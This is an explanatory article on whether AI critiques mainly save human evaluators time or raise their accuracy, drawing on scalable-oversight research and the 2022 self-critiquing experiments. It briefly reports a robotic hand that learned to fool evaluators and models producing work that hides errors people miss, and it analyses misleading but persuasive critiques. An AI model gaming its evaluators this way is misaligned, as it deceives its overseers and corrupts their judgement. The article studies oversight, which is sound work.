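# Do AI critiques mainly save evaluators time or make them more accurate?

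## AI critiques and the two benefits claimed for them

An AI critique is a comment in which an AI system points out a possible flaw in a piece of work, such as an answer, a summary, a program or a contract. It is written for the evaluator, the person who has to judge that work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write such critiques, and their paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, introduces the models with an example. The narrator of a story describes a quiet king who gives no orders and does every job himself, then at the very end thanks him by name as "Minecraft Steve". A language model asked to summarise the story's setting answers that it is a medieval kingdom. The evaluator judging this summary also sees a list of possible flaws written by an AI system, one of which is "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."

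After reading a critique, the evaluator still has to check that it is correct (in this case, that the word "Minecraft" is in the last line) and then decide whether a summary with this gap is good enough. An evaluator who sees AI critiques is called assisted, and one who has only the text and the summary is called unassisted. Critiques could help the assisted evaluator reach the same judgement sooner or reach a better one, and these two benefits are easy to confuse.

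### Why evaluators want help

Developers depend on human judgement to train and test AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a language model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. For testing, *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, relies mainly on experts who compare pieces of work in pairs, because such tasks are hard to grade automatically.

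These judgements are slow to collect. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, discuss an AI system that cleans an office. Its developer would like to know how happy a user would be with the result after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the developer relies on quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, which only roughly match what the user cares about. The volume of work to judge has grown enormously since then. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that there may be too much AI output for humans to review long before it becomes too advanced for experts to understand.

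Human evaluators also miss errors. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) notes that people struggle to catch all the bugs in a large program, or all the false statements in a long essay. A model trained on human judgements may learn to produce work that looks good but contains the kinds of errors people overlook. Evaluators may miss more errors because companies often pay them per example, which rewards cutting corners, as Casper and colleagues observe in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

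The hope behind critiques is that checking a flaw is easier than finding it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, illustrate this with a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that it does what the client wanted. If an AI system identifies a few lines as flawed, a person can quickly read them and judge whether they are, and one confirmed flaw proves that the contract is bad. However, refuting even a hundred critiques does not prove that the contract is good, because the list may omit a serious flaw. To approve the contract, the evaluator must either read it all or trust that the AI would have found anything serious.

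In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a training scheme called recursive reward modelling. People first train AI assistants on narrow tasks that they can judge unaided, then use those assistants to help judge a more capable system, and repeat the process. For a system that writes fantasy novels, the assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop.

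### Less time or better judgements

If AI critiques save time, an evaluator who uses them reaches the same accuracy as an unassisted one, but sooner. The claim that critiques improve accuracy is stronger. It means that an assisted evaluator reaches an accuracy that the same person would not reach alone, however long they spent. On a time–accuracy curve, which plots an evaluator's accuracy against time spent, the accuracy gain raises the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens out.

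The same critique can save one evaluator time and make another more accurate. An evaluator who plays Minecraft but skimmed the end of the story would have caught the omission with another minute's reading, so the critique saves that minute. An evaluator who has never heard of the game and has nowhere to look it up could keep rereading the story and still take "Minecraft Steve" for an odd surname. The critique gives this person information that more reading would not. A better score after ten minutes with critiques than after ten minutes without them therefore doesn't show which benefit the critiques provided, because the unassisted evaluator might have reached the same score in fifteen minutes or might never have reached it.

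The distinction between saving time and improving accuracy matters first for cost. Suppose an unassisted evaluator needs ten minutes per summary and an assisted one needs six, at equal accuracy. A batch of 600 summaries then takes 60 hours instead of 100. Three assisted evaluators or five unassisted ones could finish it in 20 hours each. The critiques save two people's wages, which may be a lot of money, but a developer without critiques could get equally accurate judgements by hiring two more evaluators.

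Hiring more evaluators does not raise the limit on how accurate they can be. If nobody in the pool knows Minecraft, additional evaluators will pass the summary too, and a majority vote will make the mistake look like a consensus. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that people judged from flat images, trying to tell whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because from that angle nobody could tell whether it had a grip. More annotators would have seen the same images, whereas a comment from a system with access to the hand's true position would have supplied the missing information.

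Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction in general terms. They class simple mistakes as tractable if people make them for lack of time, attention or care. They class failures as fundamental if they remain even when people have perfect information and extended time, because the work is too hard for them to judge. If a failure is fundamental, saving time only lets evaluators reach the same wrong answer sooner.

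Hiring more evaluators is an imperfect substitute for critiques even when the goal is speed. Specialists may be scarce at any wage, and a larger staff does not help much when one urgent decision depends on one careful reading. The accuracy ceiling also depends on who the evaluators are, and a single recruit who plays Minecraft would raise it. The contrast between the two benefits therefore assumes that new hires have the same skills as existing evaluators. A developer who could recruit better ones has another way to improve accuracy.

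Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, a term that covers both saving evaluators' time and making them more accurate. Amodei and colleagues described the difficulty as a "limited oversight budget", meaning a shortage of human time. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, and proposes experiments on tasks where unaided people fail and specialists succeed. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "amplified oversight" for work on the quality of judgement, because "scalable" can also refer to handling a large number of inputs. Bodkin and colleagues worry mainly about volume. If they are right that volume will become a problem first, saving time would matter more in the near term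 than the literature on superhuman systems suggests, at least for code that a competent reviewer could judge given enough time.

### Flaws found and verdicts reached

An evaluator can get better at finding flaws without getting better at judging, so accuracy needs three separate measures. Flaw recall is the share of real flaws that the evaluator finds. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Verdict accuracy is how often the evaluator's final judgement is correct.

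In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has five summaries, A to E, and should reject any with a real flaw and accept the rest. A, B and C contain eight real flaws in total, and D and E have none.

| Summary | Real flaws | Unassisted: flaws reported | Unassisted verdict | Assisted: flaws reported | Assisted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 real | reject (right) | 3 real, 1 false | reject (right) |
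| B | 3 | 2 real | reject (right) | 3 real | reject (right) |
| C | 1 | none | accept (wrong) | none | accept (wrong) |
| D | 0 | 1 false | reject (wrong) | 1 false | reject (wrong) |
| E | 0 | none | accept (right) | none | accept (right) |

Without help, the evaluator reports five flaws and four are real, so precision is 80%. There are eight real flaws in total, so recall is 50%. With critiques, the evaluator reports eight flaws and six are real, so recall rises to 75% and precision falls to 75%. Verdict accuracy is three out of five both times. Both extra real flaws were in summaries the evaluator was going to reject anyway.

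The same recall and precision can go with different verdicts, because verdicts depend on how the flaws are spread over the summaries, which neither figure measures. If one of the newly found flaws were in C instead of B, the evaluator would reject C as well, and verdict accuracy would rise to four out of five. If the real flaws stayed as they are in the table but the false report were on E instead of A, the evaluator would reject a sound summary, and verdict accuracy would drop to two out of five. Recall and precision would still be 75% in both cases.

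Which measure matters depends on how the judgement is used. In code review, each additional real bug that a reviewer reports is useful, whatever the reviewer's overall verdict on the program, because a programmer can fix it. In RLHF, the developer may collect only a rating or a choice between two answers, so finding more flaws matters only if it changes that rating or choice.

Precision also affects how long evaluation takes. Saunders and colleagues note that a model's critiques can be useful even if some are invalid, but that too many invalid ones waste the evaluator's time. An evaluator with eight critiques to check, six of them wrong, may well take longer than one with none. A tool can therefore raise recall but slow evaluators down, or save them time by listing only the most obvious flaws.

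### Over-reliance and the AI-alone baseline

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI suggestion on something the evaluator would have got right alone. In the example, this happens if the evaluator rejects summary E because of a false report from an AI critique, but would have accepted E without it. It can also happen when the critique lists no flaws. An evaluator who would have found the one flaw in a summary by reading to the end may stop halfway because the list is empty. Jain and colleagues contrast over-reliance with under-reliance, in which people disregard correct help, and a change that reduces one can easily increase the other.

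Shah and colleagues warn that evaluators might always defer to an AI that has "spoon-fed" them an answer with a persuasive explanation, which could cancel the benefit of having a person there. Overall verdict accuracy can hide this deference, so Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, calculate human accuracy separately for items the AI gets right and items it gets wrong.

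An invented example shows why. In it, the AI's own verdict is right on 80 of 100 items. An unassisted evaluator judges 60 of those 80 correctly and 14 of the other 20, for a total of 74. With the AI's help, the evaluator judges 74 of the 80 correctly but only 6 of the 20, for a total of 80. Verdict accuracy rises by six percentage points, but the evaluator now catches 6 of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of 14.

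The figure of 80 is also the AI-alone baseline, the accuracy of the AI's own verdict with no human involved. A developer can usually obtain this baseline easily by asking a model that writes critiques whether the answer has a flaw, yes or no. In this example, the assisted evaluator does better than they might have done alone with unlimited time, but only as well as the AI alone. An evaluator can achieve that gain in accuracy just by deferring to the AI. The baseline applies to time savings too. If critiques let the evaluator reach the old 74 in half the time, the AI alone still reaches 80 and takes no human time.

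A human who only matches the baseline can still be useful, because the human and the AI may be wrong about different items. Shi and colleagues use "opportunity" for the share of items on which the human is right and the AI is wrong. They add it to the AI's own accuracy to get the highest accuracy that any rule for choosing between the two verdicts could achieve. With critiques, this evaluator is more accurate overall but is right on fewer of the items the AI gets wrong, so that maximum falls from 94 out of 100 (80 plus 14) to 86 (80 plus 6).

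## How accuracy grows with time, and what a critique can change

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how accuracy depends on the time people take, mostly with decisions that last less than a second. To measure a whole time–accuracy curve, the experimenter has to control when people answer. In the response-signal method, the participant sees the stimulus, waits for a beep, and then has a fraction of a second to answer. The experimenter varies the delay before the beep, and the share of correct answers at each delay gives one point on the curve. This takes a lot of data, since a conventional experiment uses six to eight delays with 100 trials each, according to Baek and Park (2023) in *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions*.

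The curves tend to have the same shape. Accuracy stays at chance for a moment, climbs quickly and then flattens out. For tasks with two possible answers, Baek and Park describe this shape with an equation that they credit to the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. Written for any chance level c, it is:

A(t) = c + (L − c)(1 − e^(−r(t − d))) for t greater than d

Here A(t) is the accuracy after time t. The chance level c is the accuracy of pure guessing, which is 0.5 with two equally likely answers and 0.25 with four. Accuracy stays at c during the starting delay d, the time before the person knows anything useful. L is the ceiling on accuracy, and the rate r sets how fast accuracy approaches it. If r is 0.2 per minute, the gap between accuracy and the ceiling shrinks by about 18% each minute and halves every three and a half minutes.

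The equation is easier to picture if we divide an evaluator's items into two groups, those they can eventually work out and those they never will. They guess on any item they haven't yet worked out. With c = 0.5 and L = 0.8, an evaluator can eventually solve 60% of the items and guesses on the other 40%, getting half of those right. The rate r is how quickly they solve the 60%. For someone who has never heard of Minecraft, the summary of the king's story belongs to the 40%.

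Many experiments apply the same equation to a different measure of accuracy, d′, as *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* does. d′ measures how well people tell two kinds of item apart, regardless of which answer they tend to favour. Separating this ability from that tendency matters for verdicts too, because critiques that list only flaws could make an evaluator more inclined to reject everything.

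### What a critique does to the curve

Critiques take time to read, which lengthens d. If an evaluator spends a minute on them before opening the document, the whole curve moves a minute to the right. If a critique points to the right place, the evaluator gets that minute back because they no longer have to search everywhere else, which raises r. A critique that supplies missing knowledge raises L, because the evaluator can then solve items they otherwise never would.

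A false critique can lower L, the accuracy ceiling, if the evaluator relies on it too much. The error is permanent if further reading does not change the evaluator's mind. When there are two possible answers, an evaluator who guesses is already right half the time, so a critique that replaces a guess with the correct answer gains half an item on average, while one that misleads the evaluator on an item they would have solved loses a whole item. Critiques therefore have to correct two guessed items for each solved item they turn into an error to keep L from falling.

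A critique can also change the accuracy an evaluator starts from. Instead of starting with a guess, the evaluator can adopt the verdict the critique implies without checking it. If the AI's verdict is right 70% of the time, the evaluator will be 70% accurate as soon as they have read the critique. This only matches the AI-alone baseline, because the evaluator has not yet contributed any judgment of their own.

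### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator chooses between two answers, so c = 0.5. Without a critique, they have L = 0.80, r = 0.2 per minute and d = 1 minute. After five minutes their accuracy is 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.8)), or about 66.5%.

The first of two invented critiques, the pointer critique, shows where to look and contains only what the evaluator could have found alone. It doubles r to 0.4 and leaves L and d unchanged. The second, the knowledge critique, supplies a fact the evaluator lacks but takes an extra minute to read, so L = 0.90, r = 0.2 and d = 2.

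| Minutes spent | Unassisted | Pointer critique | Knowledge critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.4% | 59.9% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 73.9% | 68.0% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 79.2% | 81.9% |
| 20 | 79.3% | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| No limit | 80% | 80% | 90% |

At five minutes, the pointer critique raises accuracy by 7.4 percentage points and the knowledge critique by only 1.5. A study that stopped everyone at five minutes would find a clear gain from the pointer critique and might not detect the gain from the knowledge critique. At twenty minutes, the pointer critique adds less than one point and the knowledge critique almost ten.

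The pointer critique raises accuracy at five minutes only by saving time. Doubling r makes every minute after the first count double, so an unassisted evaluator reaches the same 73.9% after nine minutes. With the knowledge critique, accuracy passes 80% at about nine minutes, and after that no unassisted evaluator can match it, however long they work.

The unassisted curve and the knowledge-critique curve cross at about 4.2 minutes. Before that, evaluators are less accurate with the knowledge critique than without it, because its benefit doesn't yet make up for the minute spent reading it. The curves for the two critiques cross at about 8.1 minutes, so which critique is better depends on how long evaluators have. In practice, they may not have long. Research attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County average about four minutes on each debt-collection case they check for a default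 judgment (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*).

When the curves cross, a short trial can also favour a tool that makes careful evaluators less accurate. Suppose a critique doubles the rate but is sometimes wrong and persuasive, so that r = 0.4 and L = 0.75. At five minutes, the assisted evaluator scores 70.0%, compared with 66.5% unassisted. The advantage disappears at about nine minutes, and at twenty the assisted evaluator scores 75.0%, compared with 79.3% unassisted.

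### A new curve or a new stopping point

In a self-paced study, evaluators decide when to stop, so each condition yields a single point, its average time and average accuracy. If that point differs with critiques, either the critiques changed the curve of accuracy over time or the evaluators stopped at a different place on the same curve.

Sperling and Dosher (1986), in *Strategy and Optimization in Human Information Processing*, describe a standard model of when people stop gathering evidence and answer. A person collects unreliable evidence until the balance in favour of one answer reaches a threshold, then gives that answer. They compare this to tossing a coin that lands on one side 55% of the time and deciding which side that is once either heads or tails leads by a fixed number.

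With such a coin, someone who stops at a lead of five is right about 73% of the time and needs 23 tosses on average. Someone who waits for a lead of ten is right about 88% of the time but needs 76 tosses. If the coin instead lands on its favoured side 60% of the time, a lead of five is enough for 88% accuracy, after only about 19 tosses. In this example, greater caution and better evidence produce the same accuracy and differ only in the time taken.

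Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, make the same distinction in experiments. Stimulus difficulty affects the quality of the information, while instructions to be fast or accurate affect how much information people require before they answer.

A critique may affect both how long evaluators spend and how accurate they are. An evaluator may feel entitled to stop after confirming one flaw, or obliged to check all eight flaws on a list. Instructions matter too. Sperling and Dosher point out that the usual instruction, to be as fast as possible and make few mistakes, sets two incompatible goals and leaves each person to decide how to balance them.

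Even small differences in caution can make response times misleading. Pachella (1973), in *The Interpretation of Reaction Time in Information Processing Research*, discusses an experiment by Theios in which people named digits on a screen. The digits appeared with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, and average naming times ranged only from 346 to 357 milliseconds. Theios concluded that probability had no effect on how people process the digits. But participants erred 6% of the time on the rarest digits and only 1% or 2% on the most common. In a near-repeat of one condition, other participants erred less than 1% of the time and took about 100 milliseconds longer. Pachella therefore thought people might have needed up to 100 milliseconds more for the rare digits if they had been equally careful with all of them, in which case the similar times hid a real difference in difficulty.

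Even if stopping is not the problem, and a study establishes beyond doubt that assisted evaluators score 73.9% at five minutes and unassisted ones 66.5%, those scores don't show how the critique changed the curve. The curve for the pointer critique, which has a ceiling of 80%, passes through 73.9% at five minutes. So does a curve with the unassisted rate and delay and a ceiling of 93.5%. At twenty minutes, the first curve is at 80.0% and the second at 92.5%. Sperling and Dosher make a similar point about experiments on divided attention, where comparing tasks by one data point from each can get even the direction of a difference wrong.

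Sorting self-paced judgements by how long they took does not recover the curve, because evaluators spend longest on the items that give them trouble. *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information* reports that different studies have found positive, zero and negative links between speed and success in tests. In one comparison, faster work went with more success in reading and less in problem solving. The stopping rule can also erase the link. *Fast and slow errors* explains that in a simple version of Ratcliff's model, hurrying people makes them less accurate, yet within each condition their quick and slow answers are equally accurate.

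In *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* (2019), De Boeck and Jeon point out that the same person would show more ability and less speed if they put more weight on accuracy. A cognitive test therefore measures ability and speed only at the balance that person chose.

### What each pair of results allows one to conclude

The following cases assume that a self-paced study randomly assigned evaluators to the two conditions, and that unassisted accuracy never falls with more time.

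If assisted evaluators are both faster and more accurate, the critiques have changed the curve of accuracy over time. Greater caution cannot explain the result, because spending less time never raises accuracy on the unassisted curve. But the ceiling may or may not have risen. Suppose unassisted evaluators stop after ten minutes with 75.0% accuracy, those with the pointer critique stop after eight minutes with 78.2%, and those with the knowledge critique stop after nine with 80.1%. Both critiques make evaluators faster and more accurate, but only the knowledge critique raises accuracy above what unassisted evaluators could reach with more time.

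When evaluators reach the same accuracy in less time, the critique may only be saving time, or it may also raise the accuracy they could eventually reach. With the pointer critique, evaluators reach 75.0% accuracy after five and a half minutes instead of ten. With the knowledge critique, they reach it after about 6.9 minutes and would become more accurate if they continued. If they stop at 75.0%, they only save time, and the result doesn't show the higher accuracy they could have reached.

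The critiques may also have no benefit at all. Pachella warns that on the flat part of a curve, very different times go with nearly the same accuracy. In the example, an unassisted evaluator reaches 79.3% accuracy after twenty minutes and 79.8% after twenty-five. A group that stopped five minutes sooner because an AI's presence reassured them would look faster and equally accurate, but they could have saved those minutes without any critiques. Finding no difference in accuracy also doesn't prove that accuracy is equal. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI highlighting cut the time law students spent on legal complaints by 30% "without a measured quality drop". Near the ceiling, skipping many minutes of work can lower accuracy by too little to measure.

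The hardest result to interpret is one where critiques make evaluators slower but more accurate, although one would expect this from a critique that gives them more to think about. An unassisted evaluator who works for nine minutes instead of five improves from 66.5% to 73.9%, so the study would find the same improvement if critiques merely persuaded people to keep working. Even useless critiques could appear to help. If they only added a minute of reading, and evaluators who received them stopped at nine minutes, those evaluators would score 72.6%. That is better than the unassisted group's 66.5% at five minutes, but worse than that group would have scored at nine. A claim that critiques raise the accuracy ceiling is credible only if unassisted evaluators had stopped improving, or if others who worked for as long as the assisted group were still less accurate.

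If assisted evaluators are slower and no more accurate, the critiques had no measurable benefit by the time people stopped. If unassisted accuracy was still rising at that point, the critiques did harm, because the extra time alone should have raised accuracy. Critiques could still raise the accuracy that evaluators reach with enough time. An evaluator with the knowledge critique needs about 3.4 minutes to reach the 59.9% accuracy that an unassisted one reaches in three, but would have been more accurate than the unassisted one if both had continued past 4.2 minutes.

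Accuracy can also fall with critiques. If evaluators finish faster but are less accurate, they may only have stopped sooner on the unassisted curve, perhaps because they trusted the critiques. If they are slower and less accurate, the assisted curve lies below the unassisted one, at least at that time.

### Where the formula may fail

The equation assumes that accuracy levels off below 100%, but the early part of a curve may not show whether it does. Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, found that the log odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) rose linearly with reaction time under a wide variety of task conditions. If that line continued, accuracy would approach 100% given enough time, so a critique could only save time.

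The two forms can agree for short times and differ widely later. The unassisted evaluator in the example scores 55.4% at two minutes and 66.5% at five. A straight line in log odds through those two points gives 95% at twenty minutes, while the exponential curve gives 79%. If a study never lets unassisted evaluators work for long, its estimate of their accuracy ceiling will therefore depend mostly on the choice of equation.

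Which form is more plausible depends on whether extra time brings new evidence. Someone testing whether a coin is fair can keep tossing it until they are almost certain. Rereading a summary produces the same words each time. Evaluators with a search engine or a program they can run fall between these extremes, and their ceiling depends on their tools as much as on their knowledge. Both equations come from laboratory tasks in which people press a key within a second or so, so they apply only by analogy to an evaluator who reads, searches and changes strategy over twenty minutes.

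When reviewers list flaws, recall has a ceiling only if someone knows how many real flaws there are, and for a large program nobody may know. Suppose a reviewer finds four bugs in the first hour and two in the second. If each hour yields half as many as the one before, the total levels off at eight. If the nth hour yields 4/n bugs on average, the first two hours look identical, but the total is almost twelve after ten hours and never levels off. Without a ceiling, we can't ask whether critiques raise it, but we can still ask whether assisted reviewers remain ahead after the longest review anyone would pay for. That comparison must include precision, because a reviewer who reports every line as a bug reaches full recall at once.

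Finally, accuracy never falls in the equation, but real evaluators get tired. In *Blink rate and blink timing in children with ADHD*, accuracy dropped between the first and second quarters of a session among children with and without the disorder. The children also answered faster as the session went on, so some of the drop may have come from less caution. The decline also occurred across many trials, so it is weak evidence about long work on one item. But it suggests that an evaluator's fortieth summary may not follow the same curve as the first. If critiques shorten each review, they could help by letting evaluators finish before they tire.

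Misleading arguments could make an evaluator less accurate the longer they spend on an item. An evaluator may start with a correct impression, read a fluent but false critique, and change their mind over the next ten minutes. Unassisted evaluators face a similar risk when the work they are judging is itself persuasive. If their accuracy peaks and then declines, they do best by stopping at the peak. A study that makes them continue past it, so that both groups spend the same amount of time, would overstate the benefit of critiques.

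## Finding flaws in summaries without a time limit

In their 2022 test of AI critiques, Saunders and colleagues let evaluators decide when to stop. Each evaluator received a passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question, and had to list as many different flaws in the summary as they could. They were told to spend long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time, but to read only as much of the passage as this required. OpenAI paid them by the hour, so nobody lost money by being thorough.

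The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, or roughly 1,500 to 2,900 English words. Each question had three summaries. A model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one in good faith and one deliberately misleading, with a flaw that was hard to spot. Evaluators judged each kind of summary with or without critiques, which made six conditions. Six people worked on each question, one per condition, and none had seen the passage before.

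Assisted evaluators saw up to eight critiques, all from the model that wrote the first summary. Each critique came with the model's estimate of how helpful it was, and the most promising ones were listed first. Evaluators could click a button to copy a critique into their list and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied. They also graded how severe each flaw was and rated the summary from 1 to 7.

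### More flaws in about the same time

Assisted evaluators listed about 50% more critiques than unassisted ones. Because they might have just selected whatever the model offered, the researchers asked the writers of the misleading summaries to check the critiques. The writers, who knew which flaw they had planted, judged whether evaluators had found it and whether the other critiques were valid.

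| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model-written summaries with at least one critique | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The gap of 18 percentage points for planted flaws is unlikely to be chance. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the gap is about two and a half times its own standard error. In one misleading summary of the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs, the writer had changed a sentence about the police service and ministry staff to be about judges and ministry staff. The unassisted evaluator listed two omissions but missed this error, while the assisted evaluator copied a model critique that pointed it out.

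Precision hardly changed with assistance, but evaluators wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones rose too. The figures imply about 0.23 invalid critiques per summary without assistance and 0.39 with it, an increase of roughly 70%. Most of the added critiques were minor, and most of the model's critiques concerned omissions. Evaluators also found more major and critical flaws, but Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assisted critiques were fairly unimportant or nit-picky.

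Assisted evaluators gave model-written summaries lower ratings, but the researchers had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, so nobody can tell whether the lower ratings were more accurate. Finding a flaw also did not always lower the rating. In one misleading summary, soldiers took a girl's mother instead of her father. The assisted evaluator copied the critique that corrected this error, graded the flaw critical, and still gave the summary 7 out of 7. The unassisted evaluator found the same flaw and gave the summary 5.

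Assisted evaluators took only slightly longer than unassisted ones, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared people who had listed the same number of critiques. Each additional critique was associated with about one more minute of work. The researchers excluded times over an hour, which they attributed to breaks and faulty timers.

### More flaws, or less time per flaw

In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues describe an earlier test that varied the number of critiques shown to evaluators. The last column below is the time divided by the number of critiques that evaluators listed.

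| Model critiques shown | Minutes taken | Critiques listed | Minutes per critique listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

With eight model critiques, evaluators listed 77% more flaws in the same six and a quarter minutes. It is also correct to call this a time saving, because they needed 44% less time per flaw. A software company that wants as many bug reports as possible for its money might prefer to look at the time per flaw, while a developer who worries about what evaluators overlook would prefer to look at the number of flaws found.

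The time per flaw is an average that includes reading time, so an unassisted evaluator who worked for another eight and a half minutes might find three more flaws or none. Some of the time saved is also typing time, since an assisted evaluator can click a button instead of writing a sentence. That saving would disappear in a task where evaluators only give a rating.

Seeing four critiques may have helped evaluators work faster as well as find more flaws. They finished 27 seconds sooner than unassisted evaluators, but the standard error is about 25 seconds, so the difference could easily be chance. With eight critiques instead of four, evaluators found another quarter of a flaw per summary on average and spent 26 more seconds. A short list may therefore save evaluators a little time, while a longer one may lead them to spend that time finding more flaws.

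### Why the benefit changed with the task

Two other experiments in the appendices produced mainly time savings. In one, the researchers retrained the model to support its critiques with quotations. Clicking on a critique highlighted the relevant words in the passage or the summary, and buttons let the evaluator jump to them. This saved a little under a minute and did not change the number of flaws people found. A simple program that highlighted the longest strings of text shared by the critique and the passage saved almost as much time.

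Highlighting helps an evaluator check a suspected flaw, but it does not suggest new ones. This may explain why it saved time without raising recall. Evaluators could have spent the minute they saved looking for more flaws, but apparently they either didn't or found none.

In the other experiment, which Saunders and colleagues tried first, evaluators compared answers and chose the better one, as they do in RLHF. Critiques helped them choose faster. To measure accuracy, the researchers took the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the truth. Human-written critiques made a single evaluator significantly more accurate by this standard, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the noise. The researchers gave up on the task because it needed far more labour to show any effect.

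The different result makes sense because the two tasks end differently. Someone choosing between two summaries can stop once one is clearly worse, since another minor omission seldom reverses the choice. A critique that exposes a serious flaw therefore lets them decide sooner. Listing flaws has no natural end, and the evaluators had been asked to be thorough, so they had reason to use any time they saved to look for more flaws.

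A gain in accuracy is also much harder to detect in comparisons. If critiques raised accuracy from 75% to 80%, an experimenter would need about 1,100 comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain by the usual statistical standards. Five more people, working unassisted, would have to judge every item to establish the correct answer. Even then, the standard is unfair to assisted evaluators, because the experimenter would mark them wrong if they changed their choice over a flaw that all five people missed.

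The abandoned experiment is therefore weak evidence that critiques don't improve choices. The human-written critiques succeeded, which suggests that better critiques could improve them. In 2022, evaluators found the model's critiques substantially less helpful than human ones, but that gap may have closed. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that simulates participants in a behavioural experiment and criticises its design. Four of the paper's authors gave the tool's critiques an average rating of 2.44 for importance and validity, compared with 1.53 for critiques by humans. But they were judging their own system, and they did not test whether its critiques made anyone else's choices more accurate.

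### Could the evaluators have found the flaws alone?

Paul Christiano, a researcher who had previously worked with the OpenAI team, found the results encouraging but the control for time not very satisfying. He did not explain why, but the control has two problems. First, comparing people who listed the same number of critiques is unfair because assistance itself changes how many they list. An unassisted evaluator who found three flaws was probably more diligent, or had a worse summary, than an assisted one who clicked on three suggestions. Second, evaluators who list more critiques may take longer because each flaw takes time to write up, or they may find more flaws because they search for longer. If the second explanation is true, a small difference in time could account for much of the gain.

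Assisted evaluators probably did not find more flaws by searching longer. Most of the critiques they submitted came from the model's list, and they copied about as many as unassisted evaluators found in total. Since they submitted 50% more critiques overall, they wrote only about half as many of their own as unassisted evaluators did. Together with the equal times in the test of zero and eight critiques, this is good evidence that the model's critiques helped evaluators find more flaws in a given time.

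Christiano's objection is stronger against the claim that critiques raise the accuracy evaluators can reach without a time limit. Nobody made the unassisted evaluators continue, so the experiment does not show whether more time would have made them more accurate. Several details suggest that it would have. The researchers had asked for misleading summaries that were clearly wrong but would take readers a long time to recognise as wrong, so someone who kept going should have been able to find the planted flaws. OpenAI acknowledged that evaluating these summaries was not difficult for people and took only about ten minutes. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, just reading the passages would take six to twelve minutes.

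The model had also learned to write critiques from examples by the same pool of people as the evaluators, and Saunders and colleagues thought it unlikely to produce a critique that no evaluator would have written. They describe the result as using the model to make the evaluators more careful. Most of the missed flaws look like what Casper and colleagues call tractable mistakes, which people make because they lack time or attention.

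The model's critiques may have helped about as much as a second evaluator would have, which would make them a way to save labour. If two unassisted people each have a 27% chance of finding a planted flaw, and their chances are independent, at least one of them will find it 47% of the time, compared with 45% for one assisted evaluator. The true figure for two people will be lower, because some flaws are harder to find than others and both people will tend to miss those.

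However, the evaluators had unlimited time and instructions to be thorough, and still missed 73% of the planted flaws. Another ten minutes might have revealed the flaw about the judges, but an evaluator who believed they had finished had no reason to keep looking. The experiment therefore shows that critiques raise the share of flaws people find by the time they choose to stop. An organisation that lets its evaluators work at their own pace would catch more flaws with critiques, even though more human work might have achieved the same.

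### Flaw finding since 2025

Newer studies of flaw finding support parts of this picture, although none of those below repeats the 2022 experiment with a current model. The closest in subject is *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took summaries that people had already checked against their source texts, had a language model suggest further errors, and reviewed each suggestion themselves. The number of confirmed errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had labelled consistent with the source, 128 contained errors. No comparison group took a second look without the model, so some of the increase may come from having another careful reader.

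Unassisted evaluators also miss most of the errors in chatbots' medical answers. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers mark the sections of each answer that contained an error. Individual annotators found only about 20% of the erroneous sections that later reviewers confirmed. GPT-5 found 71% of those confirmed by medical experts and 80% of those confirmed by fact-checkers. GPT-5 had an advantage because its own suggestions helped determine which sections the reviewers examined. New runs of the model found fewer erroneous sections, but still far more than an individual annotator did.

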